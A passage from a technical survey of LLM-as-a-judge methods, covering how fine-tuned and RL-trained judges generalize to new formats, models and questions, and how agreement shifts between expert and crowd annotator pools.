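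Zhu and colleagues' main result is that JudgeLM agrees with GPT-4, which supplied its training labels, over 90% of the time. They compare this with a maximum of 82% agreement between humans on MT-Bench, although the 90% doesn't measure agreement with humans. On the PandaLM test set, which has human labels, the largest JudgeLM agreed with people on 75.2% of items, the smallest on 65.1% and GPT-4 on 66.5%. Zhu and colleagues also report that JudgeLM generalizes to single answers, longer conversations, answers about images and several other kinds of judging.

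One of their own experiments shows that a small change of format can matter. They trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 3,500 judgments without reference answers. It agreed with GPT-4 on 75.9% of pairs, but on only 73.1% when it was given a reference answer. A judge trained with reference answers reached 80.2%. Training on both kinds of prompt solved the problem.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four fine-tuned judges on each other's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to score one answer at a time, and Auto-J to do both. The first three result columns show percent accuracy or agreement on pairs, and the last shows the Pearson correlation for single scores.

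| Judge | JudgeLM test (GPT-4 labels) | PandaLM test (human labels) | Auto-J test (human labels) | Prometheus test (GPT-4 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.86 |
| Prometheus-13B, scoring each answer separately | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | – |
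| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

The test sets differ in difficulty, so each judge's gap to GPT-4 is more informative than its raw score. JudgeLM was 2 points behind GPT-4 on its own test set, 8 behind on PandaLM's and 12 behind on Auto-J's, although all three involve comparing pairs of responses. Prometheus was the only fine-tuned judge that clearly beat GPT-4, and only on its own test set. GPT-4 also wrote the labels for that set, so the lead partly reflects how well Prometheus learned to reproduce them.

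Changing the format reduced accuracy the most. Prometheus picked the better of two answers in only 16% to 29% of pairs. But when Huang and colleagues had it score each answer separately and compared the scores, its accuracy on the Auto-J test rose from 16.2% to 47.8%, higher than either JudgeLM or PandaLM. Much of its failure therefore came from the task format, and a developer could avoid that part without retraining the model.

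The fine-tuned judges also did poorly on multi-turn conversations, with 49% to 55% accuracy on MT-Bench, compared with 67% for GPT-4. They did worst on the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the wrong answer is longer or more polished than the right one. They scored 17% to 47% there, below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 scored 64% to 77%. To do worse than guessing, a judge has to favor some feature of the wrong answers, in this case probably polish.

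Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for one task. As evidence, they trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model that returns only a category or a number, on the same data. It scored 81.3% on the JudgeLM test, almost the same as JudgeLM. But on the Auto-J test it scored only 31.7%, while a Vicuna model trained on the same data scored 47.6%, so using a language model helped on that test.

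They also argue that the judges had stopped following instructions. Auto-J was 87.4% accurate at detecting toxic messages with a prompt about toxicity and 87.7% with its original, general prompt. But in their results on a safety benchmark, the adapted prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%.

These judges are small and date from 2023, but larger ones have a similar problem. *JudgePanel* (2026) compared general and specialized models on four benchmarks and found that even specialized judges with 70 billion parameters did not consistently beat general models. As a remedy, Huang and colleagues used the fine-tuned judge only where it was confident and sent the other items to GPT-4. This matched GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost.

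### Newer models, older models and unseen questions

Huang and colleagues changed the questions, the answers and the labels all at once. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, separated the first two. They describe a judge's input as a question drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{Q}$ and two responses drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{R}$:

$$\mathcal{X} = \mathcal{Q} \times \mathcal{R} \times \mathcal{R}$$

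New models change $\mathcal{R}$, and new exam questions change $\mathcal{Q}$. Both are covariate shifts, because the labels come from known answers, not from people, and so the meaning of "correct" stays the same.

The main dataset was DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems. Singh and colleagues sampled 20 responses per problem from each of nine models. The weaker models were right 17% to 26% of the time, and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. The weaker group represents older models and the stronger group newer ones, which roughly fits their release dates, though some of the stronger models are also much bigger. Each test item pairs a correct and an incorrect response from the same model, so the judge can't succeed by recognizing which model is better.

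They trained three judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, each on 70,000 pairs from one group or the other. GPT-4o wrote several explanations and verdicts for each pair. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only the outputs with the right verdict. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used a right output $y^+$ and a wrong one $y^-$ for the same pair, and minimized

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

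Here $p_0$ is the model before this training, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the new model closer to it. A third method added the two losses together.

A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the correct response in both orders. Guessing at random in each order gives 25%, and always picking the first response gives 0%. The results table shows this accuracy on questions the judges had not seen in training.

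| Judge | Training | Trained on older: older responses | Trained on older: newer responses | Trained on newer: older responses | Trained on newer: newer responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT + DPO | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
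| Ministral-8B | DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT + DPO | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT + DPO | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

#### Judging newer models

All nine judges trained on older responses did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The untrained models dropped by almost as much, an average of 3.5 points compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. Without training, Llama fell from 30.8% to 27.8%, Ministral from 33.8% to 29.1% and Mistral from 40.8% to 38.0%. Singh and colleagues take the trained judges' drop as evidence that the judges are not future-proof, but it may mostly be because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot.

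The gain from replacing the old training data is a better measure of how much that data hurt performance. Judges trained on newer responses beat those trained on older ones by 4.1 points on average when both judged newer responses. The gain was at most 2 points with SFT and between 4.0 and 7.6 points with the other two methods, and it was largest for Ministral with SFT and DPO combined. Eight of the nine judges trained on newer responses also scored higher on newer responses than on older ones, reversing the pattern seen with older training data.

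Outdated training data matters, but less than the training method. Using the combined method instead of DPO alone raised Llama's score on newer responses by over 18 points, whichever responses it had trained on.

#### Judging older models

Judges transferred better from newer responses to older ones than the reverse. On older responses, judges trained on newer ones were on average 1.1 points worse than judges trained on older ones. With DPO training, the two smaller judges improved by less than a point and Mistral lost 2.3 points, although Singh and colleagues write that DPO-trained judges consistently improved in this direction. A developer who has to choose one training set would still do better with the newer responses.

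The second dataset, MMLU-Pro, has multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Singh and colleagues trained Ministral and Mistral on 10,000 pairs from it, and all the effects were smaller. Retraining on newer responses gained 1.3 to 4.4 points, and the change on older responses ranged from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 1.4.

#### Judging unseen questions

Singh and colleagues tested fine-tuned judges on new responses from the same group of models to two sets of questions, one from the judges' training data and one the judges had never seen. In 17 of the 18 comparisons on DeepScaleR, the judges did worse on the unseen questions, and the average drop was 4.9 points. Question difficulty can't explain the drop here, because judges without fine-tuning did almost equally well on both sets.

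Mistral had the largest drops on unseen questions. It fell from 79.1% to 69.7% with DPO on newer responses, and from 81.3% to 71.1% with the combined method. Presumably the larger model had memorized more of the answers. If so, the higher scores overstated its judging ability. Most of the improvement still carried over, since 69.7% is far above the 38.0% Mistral had before training. But the unseen questions came from the same dataset, and a new subject would be a harder test.

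#### What continual training recovered

Retraining from scratch each time a new model appears takes a lot of compute, so Singh and colleagues instead trained the DPO judges from older responses for one more pass on newer ones.

| Judge | Trained on older | Then trained further on newer | Trained on newer from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
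| Mistral-24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

These are accuracies on newer responses to unseen questions. Further training recovered about half of the gap for Llama, a sixth for Mistral and nothing for Ministral. Singh and colleagues describe the remaining benefit of a full retrain as close to zero for Ministral and Mistral, but their accuracies don't support this. A weaker constraint, with $\beta$ at 0.1 instead of 1.0, helped Llama a little more but left the other two less accurate than before the extra training. The further training was shorter than a full retrain, about 1,000 steps instead of 2,800, so a longer run might have recovered more.

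### Judges trained with reinforcement learning

Many recent judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and developers train them with reinforcement learning. The judge writes several judgments for each item. Each judgment gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes judgments with above-average rewards more likely. If six of eight judgments are right, the average reward is 0.75, so each right judgment is 0.25 above average and each wrong one is 0.75 below. One might expect such a judge to pick up less of the format of its training data, because no teacher supplies the wording.

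#### A change of format, with human labels

Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge of images still works in a new format. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on six datasets with human labels to answer yes-or-no questions about a single image, such as whether it is safe. They then tested it on MJ-Bench, where the judge applies criteria it had seen in training but has to choose between two images. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, in percent.

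| Judge | Safety, one image (as in training) | Safety, two images | Match with the text, two images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.8 | 73.1 | 59.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 89.5 | 49.4 | 55.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 82.2 | 60.6 |

A developer who looked only at the first column would choose the supervised judge, but it was far worse than the untrained model at comparing two images. The judge trained with reinforcement learning kept most of its gain on safety but gained only about a point on matching images to text. That judge also learned to reason before answering, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward or the reasoning caused the difference.

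#### A change of subject

A judge trained with reinforcement learning can still lose accuracy when the subject changes. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, to choose the better of two responses. They trained it first on maths, then trained new versions with code and safety added, using about 25,000 pairs for each subject. The maths labels come almost entirely from checking answers automatically, and the code and safety labels come mostly from existing preference datasets. Each number is the average accuracy over four benchmarks.

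| Training subjects | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 62.9 | 59.9 |
| Maths | 83.9 | 68.6 | 56.3 |
| Maths and code | 84.7 | 70.5 | 55.7 |
| Maths, code and safety | 81.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 |

Training a judge on maths alone raised its accuracy on code by 5.6 points, about half the gain from training only on code, but lowered its accuracy on safety by 3.7 points. Judging maths and code requires careful checking for errors, while a safety judge has to decide whether a request is harmful and whether refusing it is right. Adding safety data restored the safety scores but lowered the maths score by 3 points.

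Training a judge on all three subjects did not improve its score on ordinary chat, which was not among them. It scored 58.1%, slightly below the untrained model's 59.4%. Su and colleagues did better by training a specialist for each subject and then training one judge to imitate all three specialists. That judge scored 61.0% on chat, still a small gain compared with those on the training subjects.

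Fine-tuning can make a judge more accurate on one benchmark outside its training data and less accurate on another. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter judge on a mixture of chat, maths, code and safety data. Its accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.3% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect small errors despite differences in style, but fell from 67.2% to 64.0% on PPE Correctness, which contains difficult reasoning problems. A simpler judge that only outputs a number was better at ranking held-out responses from the training mixture, but worse on RM-Bench. Each result comes from a single training run.

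*RoboJudge* (2026) is a clearer success. It trained a 9-billion-parameter model to judge generated videos of robots and tested it on two outside video benchmarks. On one, the model's correlation with the benchmark's labels rose from 0.18 to 0.35 for one criterion and from 0.41 to 0.57 for a second. On the other benchmark, the model improved but remained close to chance.

#### When the judged model learns from the judge

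Developers also use these judges to reward other models during training. The responses being judged then keep changing, because the model in training learns to produce responses the judge scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied this with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Versions saved partway through a judge's training sometimes produced better models than later versions did, so accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't reliably predict which judge will work best as a reward.

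## Changing who the annotators are

A new group of annotators can label the same texts differently, while the judge's scores stay the same. Measuring this effect requires texts rated by two separate groups, and few datasets have them.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same summaries

Narayanan used the 1,600 SummEval summaries, which three experts and five crowdworkers had rated on the same four criteria. The judges were six versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows correlations for the largest. Except in the last row, each panel's rating is the average of its members' ratings.

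| Raters compared | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.433 | 0.594 |
| Judge and crowd | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.073 |
| Experts and crowd | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.618 | 0.613 |

The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, so the judge didn't fail because it was too weak. Its correlation with the crowd also stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 from the smallest judge to the largest, a 64-fold increase in size, while the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55.

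Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. On relevance, they agreed with each other slightly more than the experts did.

#### Reliable ratings of the wrong thing

Reliability measures how well a panel's average rating would hold up if other people from the same pool had done the rating. If $R_1$ is the correlation between two single raters, the average of $k$ raters has reliability

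$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

For coherence, the reliability of a single rater, $R_1$, is 0.56 for the experts and 0.49 for the crowdworkers. Averaging raises reliability to 0.79 with three experts and 0.83 with five crowdworkers, so both averages are quite reliable. Researchers sometimes correct a judge's correlation for noisy labels by dividing it by $\sqrt{R_k}$, which here raises the judge's correlation with the crowd only from 0.030 to 0.033. This correction assumes that the crowd's ratings are valid apart from noise, so it attributes the remaining low correlation to the judge.

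Validity is a separate property. Ratings are valid if they measure the quality that one wants to know about, and a panel can be very consistent about something else. SummEval's purpose is to compare 16 summarization systems, so Narayanan checked how much of the variation in the ratings lies between systems:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{y}_g-\bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the rating of summary $i$, $\bar{y}$ is the average of all the ratings, and $\bar{y}_g$ is the average rating of the $n_g$ summaries from system $g$. If every system has the same average, $\eta^2$ is 0. Random ratings would give about 15/1599, or 0.009, because the 16 systems' averages would still differ a little by chance.

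Depending on the criterion, $\eta^2$ was between 0.18 and 0.34 for the experts and between 0.32 and 0.45 for the largest judge. For the crowd it was only 0.006 to 0.012, no more than expected by chance. The crowd's ratings are therefore useless for ranking these systems, however reliable they are. They did vary with the news article, which explained 11% to 16% of the variance in their ratings, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

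It remains unclear what the crowdworkers were responding to. About 83% of the variance in their average coherence rating is repeatable, but which system wrote the summary explains none of it, and which article was summarized explains only about 7 percentage points more than chance. Most of what the crowdworkers agreed on must therefore concern individual summaries, yet it is unrelated to the experts' ratings and nearly unrelated to summary length. One possible explanation, for which there is no direct evidence, is that the dataset paired crowd ratings with the wrong summaries of the right article. The crowdworkers would then still agree with each other and the articles would still differ, but the differences between systems would vanish. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing the published agreement within each panel, which would not reveal such an error.

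Narayanan looks for the cause in how the ratings were collected. Both panels had the same instructions, but only the experts had a second round in which they could see each other's scores, so the procedure changed along with the annotators. The same was true in machine translation, where expert and crowd ratings have also produced different rankings of systems.

#### Why no rescaling can help

Suppose a developer fits a linear mapping $a + bS$ to the crowd's ratings, where $S$ is the judge's score. If the ratings have variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $r$ with the score, the lowest possible mean squared error is

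$$\sigma^2(1-r^2)$$

With $r = 0.04$, the judge's score explains 0.16% of the variance in the crowd's ratings ($r^2 = 0.0016$). The best mapping from score to rating therefore gives nearly every summary the crowd's average rating.

Transferring a mapping from the experts would be worse. For simplicity, suppose that both panels' ratings have the same mean and a variance of 1. With a correlation of 0.55, the best mapping for the experts multiplies the standardized judge score by 0.55. Its mean squared error is $1 - 0.55^2 = 0.70$ on the experts' ratings, but on the crowd's it is

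$$1 - 2(0.55)(0.04) + 0.55^2 = 1.26$$

Assigning every summary the average rating would give an error of 1 for either panel. Compared with this baseline, the same mapping reduces error by 30% for the experts and increases it by 26% for the crowd.

### Two pools choosing between chatbot answers

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied a much smaller difference between annotator pools, using MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of answers. The experts have a graduate degree in the relevant subject (*ResponseRank*, 2025).

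The two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time, so a "majority" often depends on how one breaks ties. Jha avoided this problem by using the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and the crowdworkers named opposite winners on 9.2% of these items. On MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and the recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

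These figures don't show that the pools have different standards. Suppose every annotator, expert or not, independently has an 80% chance of choosing the first answer. Both pairs are then unanimous on $(0.64 + 0.04)^2 = 46$% of items. They choose opposite winners on $2 \times 0.64 \times 0.04 = 5$% of all items, which is 11% of those where each pair is unanimous, even though the pools are identical. MultiPref has only two experts per item, so Jha couldn't measure how often one pair of experts would contradict another.

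The results for LLM judges are better evidence of a systematic difference. Jha tested three open models and counted the items on which the judge's verdict stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 |

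All three judges agreed more with the crowd. Across all sampled items, including those where a judge's verdict depended on the order of the answers, the difference in agreement was 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the judges it was no longer clearly different from zero. Answer order mattered more than the annotator pool, since swapping the answers reversed the judges' preferences on 24% to 45% of items.

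#### When the ranking of models changes

The expert and crowdworker pools ranked the six models in the same order, partly because there were so few models. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and the difference between two models' changes had a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

If the changes are roughly normally distributed, two models whose win rates are 2.2 points apart have about a 20% chance of trading places. Ten models spread evenly over the same range would have nine gaps of that size. If each neighboring pair trades places independently, the chance that at least one does is about $1 - 0.8^9 = 0.87$. Jha calculates 0.86 for ten models, 0.28 for six and over 0.99 for twenty.

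A ranking averages over thousands of items, so many disagreements cancel out, but they still matter when a developer uses the labels individually, for instance to choose examples for a prompt or to train a judge.

### Ratings of empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings by experts, crowdworkers and LLM judges of 200 conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. The raters answered 21 questions, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions.

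The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but much less with the crowd. The median weighted kappa over the 21 questions was 0.60 between the judge and the experts, 0.58 between experts, and 0.30 between the judge and the crowd.

In one conversation, the supporter replies, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker also found it dismissive, but another thought it validated the person's emotions, a third thought it encouraged the person to say more, and a fourth thought it showed understanding.

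The comparison favours the experts in two ways. First, the judge was already partly aligned to them, because three of the paper's authors served as the experts and the judge's prompt contained the team's own account of empathic communication, along with three examples that experts had scored. Second, one of the four sources of conversations had only one crowdworker rating per item, which makes the crowd's labels noisier.

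Part of the gap might be easy to correct, because the crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions and weighted kappa penalizes such differences in level. An offset fitted to the crowd's labels could remove these differences. In SummEval, by contrast, no offset would make the judge's scores informative about the crowd's ratings. Kumar and colleagues don't test a correction, so we don't know how much of the gap would remain.

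The experts' ratings aren't necessarily the right target either. For nine of the questions, the people who had shared their problems also rated the replies. On six of these, the crowd agreed with them more than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that this could be because both groups rate generously. Still, a company that wants to know whether users feel understood may need different labels from a school that teaches counselling.

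### Why judges agree with experts in one dataset and the crowd in another

"Expert" means something different in each study. SummEval's experts did a second round of rating, which made their ratings more consistent and probably easier to predict. MultiPref's experts have a relevant degree, but they didn't reconcile their labels, and they disagreed on half the items. But a second round can't fully explain why a judge agrees with experts, because the experts in the empathy study rated independently and the judge still agreed with them.

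The kind of question may matter more. In the SummEval and empathy studies, raters applied named criteria, and the judge's prompt described those criteria. An expert who carefully applies the same written definition as the model could easily give similar ratings. The MultiPref comparison uses overall preferences, which leave more room for taste. Its experts may also notice factual errors that the crowdworkers and the judges miss, although Jha doesn't test this.

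Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowd preferences, because developers often train open models on ratings from paid crowdworkers. The training data for these judges isn't public, so this is a guess. Jha had first attributed the gap to noise in the labels, which implied that more consistent judges would show a larger gap. They showed a smaller one, and Jha withdrew the explanation.

No one has run the same judge on all three datasets, so differences between the judges could also affect the results. For now, a developer can't tell from annotators' job titles which pool a judge will match.

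### Fitting on some people and testing on others

Narayanan, Jha, and Kumar and colleagues all compare agreement. None of them tests transfer directly, which would require fitting a correction to one annotator pool's labels and testing it on the other's. Lyu and colleagues transferred corrections from HelpSteer2 to SummEval, but that changed the task as well as the annotators.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people rated how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text is, then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict a particular person's rating. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the person's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number for that person.

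When the texts were new but the annotators were familiar, the ID helped a great deal and the demographic details helped a little. When the annotators were new, neither was noticeably better than the text alone. An ID can't help with someone the model has never seen. Demographic details might, but Orlikowski and colleagues found that they had mostly helped with familiar annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so the traits worked like an ID.

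All the fine-tuned models still predicted new annotators' ratings better than an untrained model did, so fitting a judge to some members of a pool can help with other members of the same pool. But this was a mild change, and moving from crowdworkers to experts would be harder. Both groups came from the same recruitment and had the same instructions, and the test texts could also appear in the training data with other people's ratings.

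*Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) reports that predictors using the scores of four LLM judges, fitted on two collections of counselling sessions, had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the expert ratings in a third. Predictors fitted within the third collection reached 0.47. With equal amounts of training data, the difference was still 0.04, so having more data explains only part of it. The experiment changes the whole collection, so it doesn't isolate the effect of new raters.

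### Telling the judge whose ratings to predict

If the target group is known, a developer could describe it in the prompt and ask the judge to answer as one of its members, which requires no new labels. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this approach with 23 open models on three of the datasets that Orlikowski and colleagues had combined: politeness, intimacy and offensiveness.

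They compared the judge's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the ratings that people in each group actually gave. If $p$ and $q$ are the two distributions, their similarity is

$$s(p,q) = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|\sum_{j\le k}p_j - \sum_{j\le k}q_j\right|$$

The sum measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. In one example, two of four men gave a comment the second-lowest rating for offensiveness and two gave the middle one. Two of four women gave the lowest rating, one the middle and one the highest. Comparing averages would miss this difference because both groups have the same average. The four cumulative differences are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which sum to 1, so $s$ is $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$.

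Without any description, the judges matched White and college-educated annotators best. Their similarity to White annotators exceeded their similarity to Black annotators by an average of 0.089 for base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.089 is equivalent to moving a third of the probability by one step on the scale.

Adding a description improved the average match for 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, left two unchanged and hurt five. The average effect on the instruction-tuned models was close to zero because gains for White annotators and men offset losses for Black and Asian annotators and women. The losses were largest for offensiveness, where asking a judge to answer as a Black annotator lowered its similarity to Black annotators' ratings by 0.074.

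The next table shows why, with offensiveness ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the average for instruction-tuned models.

| Group in the prompt | Group's actual difference from the average rating | Change in the judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

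Women rated comments almost the same as annotators overall, but the judges gave higher offensiveness ratings when asked to answer as a woman. Black annotators did rate comments as more offensive, but when the judges were asked to answer as a Black person, they raised their ratings by more than the real difference. The judges already overestimated offensiveness before they were given an identity, so raising their ratings took them further from the annotators they were meant to imitate.

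On politeness, the same kind of shift helped. The judges' average rating was 0.38 and people's was 0.58, so raising the judges' ratings brought them closer to those of almost any group. But only 5 of 11 descriptions moved the judges in the direction in which the described group differed from the average. The prompt often works like an offset chosen without looking at labels. It can improve the match even when the model has learned nothing about the group, so an improvement on one task gives little reason to expect one on the next.

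### Training on the distribution of labels

Another remedy is to train the judge to predict how a population's ratings are distributed instead of only the most common label. The uncertainty of a judge without this training can't be used instead, because *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found no correlation between the spread of a judge's predicted scores and the disagreement among annotators.

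Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, fine-tune the judge to minimize

$$\alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(q, r)$$

Here $p$ is the share of annotators who chose each label, $q$ is the judge's prediction and $r$ is the majority label. The first term penalizes differences between $p$ and $q$, and the second penalizes a low predicted probability for the majority label. During training, the method also changes $p$ slightly in whatever direction makes the judge's prediction worst. This is meant to keep the judge from learning quirks of the few people who happened to rate an item.

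Chen and colleagues report that the trained judges match human distributions better than judges trained on majority labels. However, they split each dataset at random, so the training and test labels come from the same people or the same pools. Small changes to $p$ protect against the noise in a small sample of raters, but a new pool can differ in the same direction on every item. SummEval shows why the population needs a precise definition. Chen and colleagues describe its ratings as coming from experts and crowdworkers. If a distribution combines all eight people, five of the votes come from the crowdworkers, whose ratings can't be predicted from the experts' ratings.

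Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, define the target more explicitly. For a pair of answers $x$, it is the probability $p^*(x)$ that a random member of the population prefers the second one. One of their methods needs only a single vote $y$ per item, which is 1 if the voter preferred the second answer and 0 otherwise. The judge states a probability $p$ and receives the reward $1 - (p-y)^2$. Its average reward is

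$$1 - p^*(1-p)^2 - (1-p^*)p^2 = 1 - p^*(1-p^*) - (p-p^*)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $p$, so the judge's best output is $p^*$. If 70% of people prefer the second answer, the best output is 0.7, even though no single vote is 0.7.

Training Gemma-2-9B on 50,000 such votes reduced the mean squared error of its probabilities, measured against the vote shares from ten votes per item, from 0.116 to 0.076. Temperature scaling alone reduced it to 0.084, about four fifths of the improvement. Training had a clearer effect on which answer the model chose, which temperature scaling can't change. The model's agreement with the majority rose from 81% to 87%.

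In this experiment, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, cast all the votes in place of people while playing randomly chosen personas, and Occhipinti and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that such personas reproduce real groups. But Li and colleagues also tested the trained judge on PandaLM, where three people had labelled each item, so the training and test labels came from different sources. The judge matched the human majority on 73% of items, compared with 66% for GPT-4. Li and colleagues don't give the untrained model's result on that test, so it's unclear how much the training contributed. The test also measured only agreement with the majority, not whether the judge's stated probabilities matched the share of people who held each view.

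### What the alternative annotator test justifies

Calderon and colleagues designed a test for a narrower question, whether a judge can stand in for one more annotator from a given pool. The test requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that all of them have rated.

Suppose three experts have rated the same summaries. A researcher sets aside the first expert and checks, for each summary, whether the judge's score or that expert's rating is closer to the ratings of the other two. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of summaries on which the judge is at least as close as the expert, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the expert is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge wins against this expert if the data show, with statistical significance, that

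$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

The researcher repeats this for the other two experts and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half the annotators.

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the judge is than a human annotator. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With 0.2, a judge that is at least as close on 60% of summaries can win against an expert who is at least as close on 70%, given enough summaries. Passing therefore means that the judge is close enough to an expert given the savings, even if it isn't as good.

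Passing the test justifies using the judge in place of another annotator of the same kind, on the same task. Calderon and colleagues recommend running a separate test for each domain and reporting who the annotators were. On SummEval, they tested six models against the three experts. None passed with a plain prompt, but two passed when the prompt included four examples with human labels. Those two had seen labels from the panel they were tested against, and their results don't show whether they could replace a crowdworker.

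The test also favours the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge returns the annotators' majority label for categories, or their average for numerical ratings. A judge could pass even if it always misses insults that only one annotator recognizes. For subjective tasks, they propose a version of the test that gives minority opinions more weight.

Inconsistent annotators can make the test too easy. In SummEval, two crowdworkers' coherence ratings had a correlation of about 0.49. If each one's ratings have the same mean and variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared difference between them is $2\sigma^2(1 - 0.49) = 1.02\sigma^2$. A judge that gave every summary the average rating, without reading any of them, would have a mean squared difference of $\sigma^2$ from a crowdworker, so by this measure it would be as close to the crowd as another crowdworker. The test counts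 items instead of averaging squared differences, so this judge wouldn't necessarily pass. Still, researchers should report how well the annotators agree and use a smaller $\varepsilon$ when they agree poorly, as Calderon and colleagues advise.

Very uneven labels cause a similar problem even with consistent experts. Mistral-7B passed the test on SummEval's consistency criterion, although its correlation with the experts over all four criteria was only 0.12. The experts gave a 5 in 89% of their consistency ratings, and Mistral also gave mostly 5s. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving items with rare labels more weight, so that a judge can't pass just by repeating the most common label.

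## Changing the label definition or the rating instructions

Even if the annotators stay the same, a new rating form might reverse the scale, move the boundaries between grades or have annotators rate a different quality. How much of the old alignment a developer can keep depends on which of these changes occurred.

### What a mapping can repair

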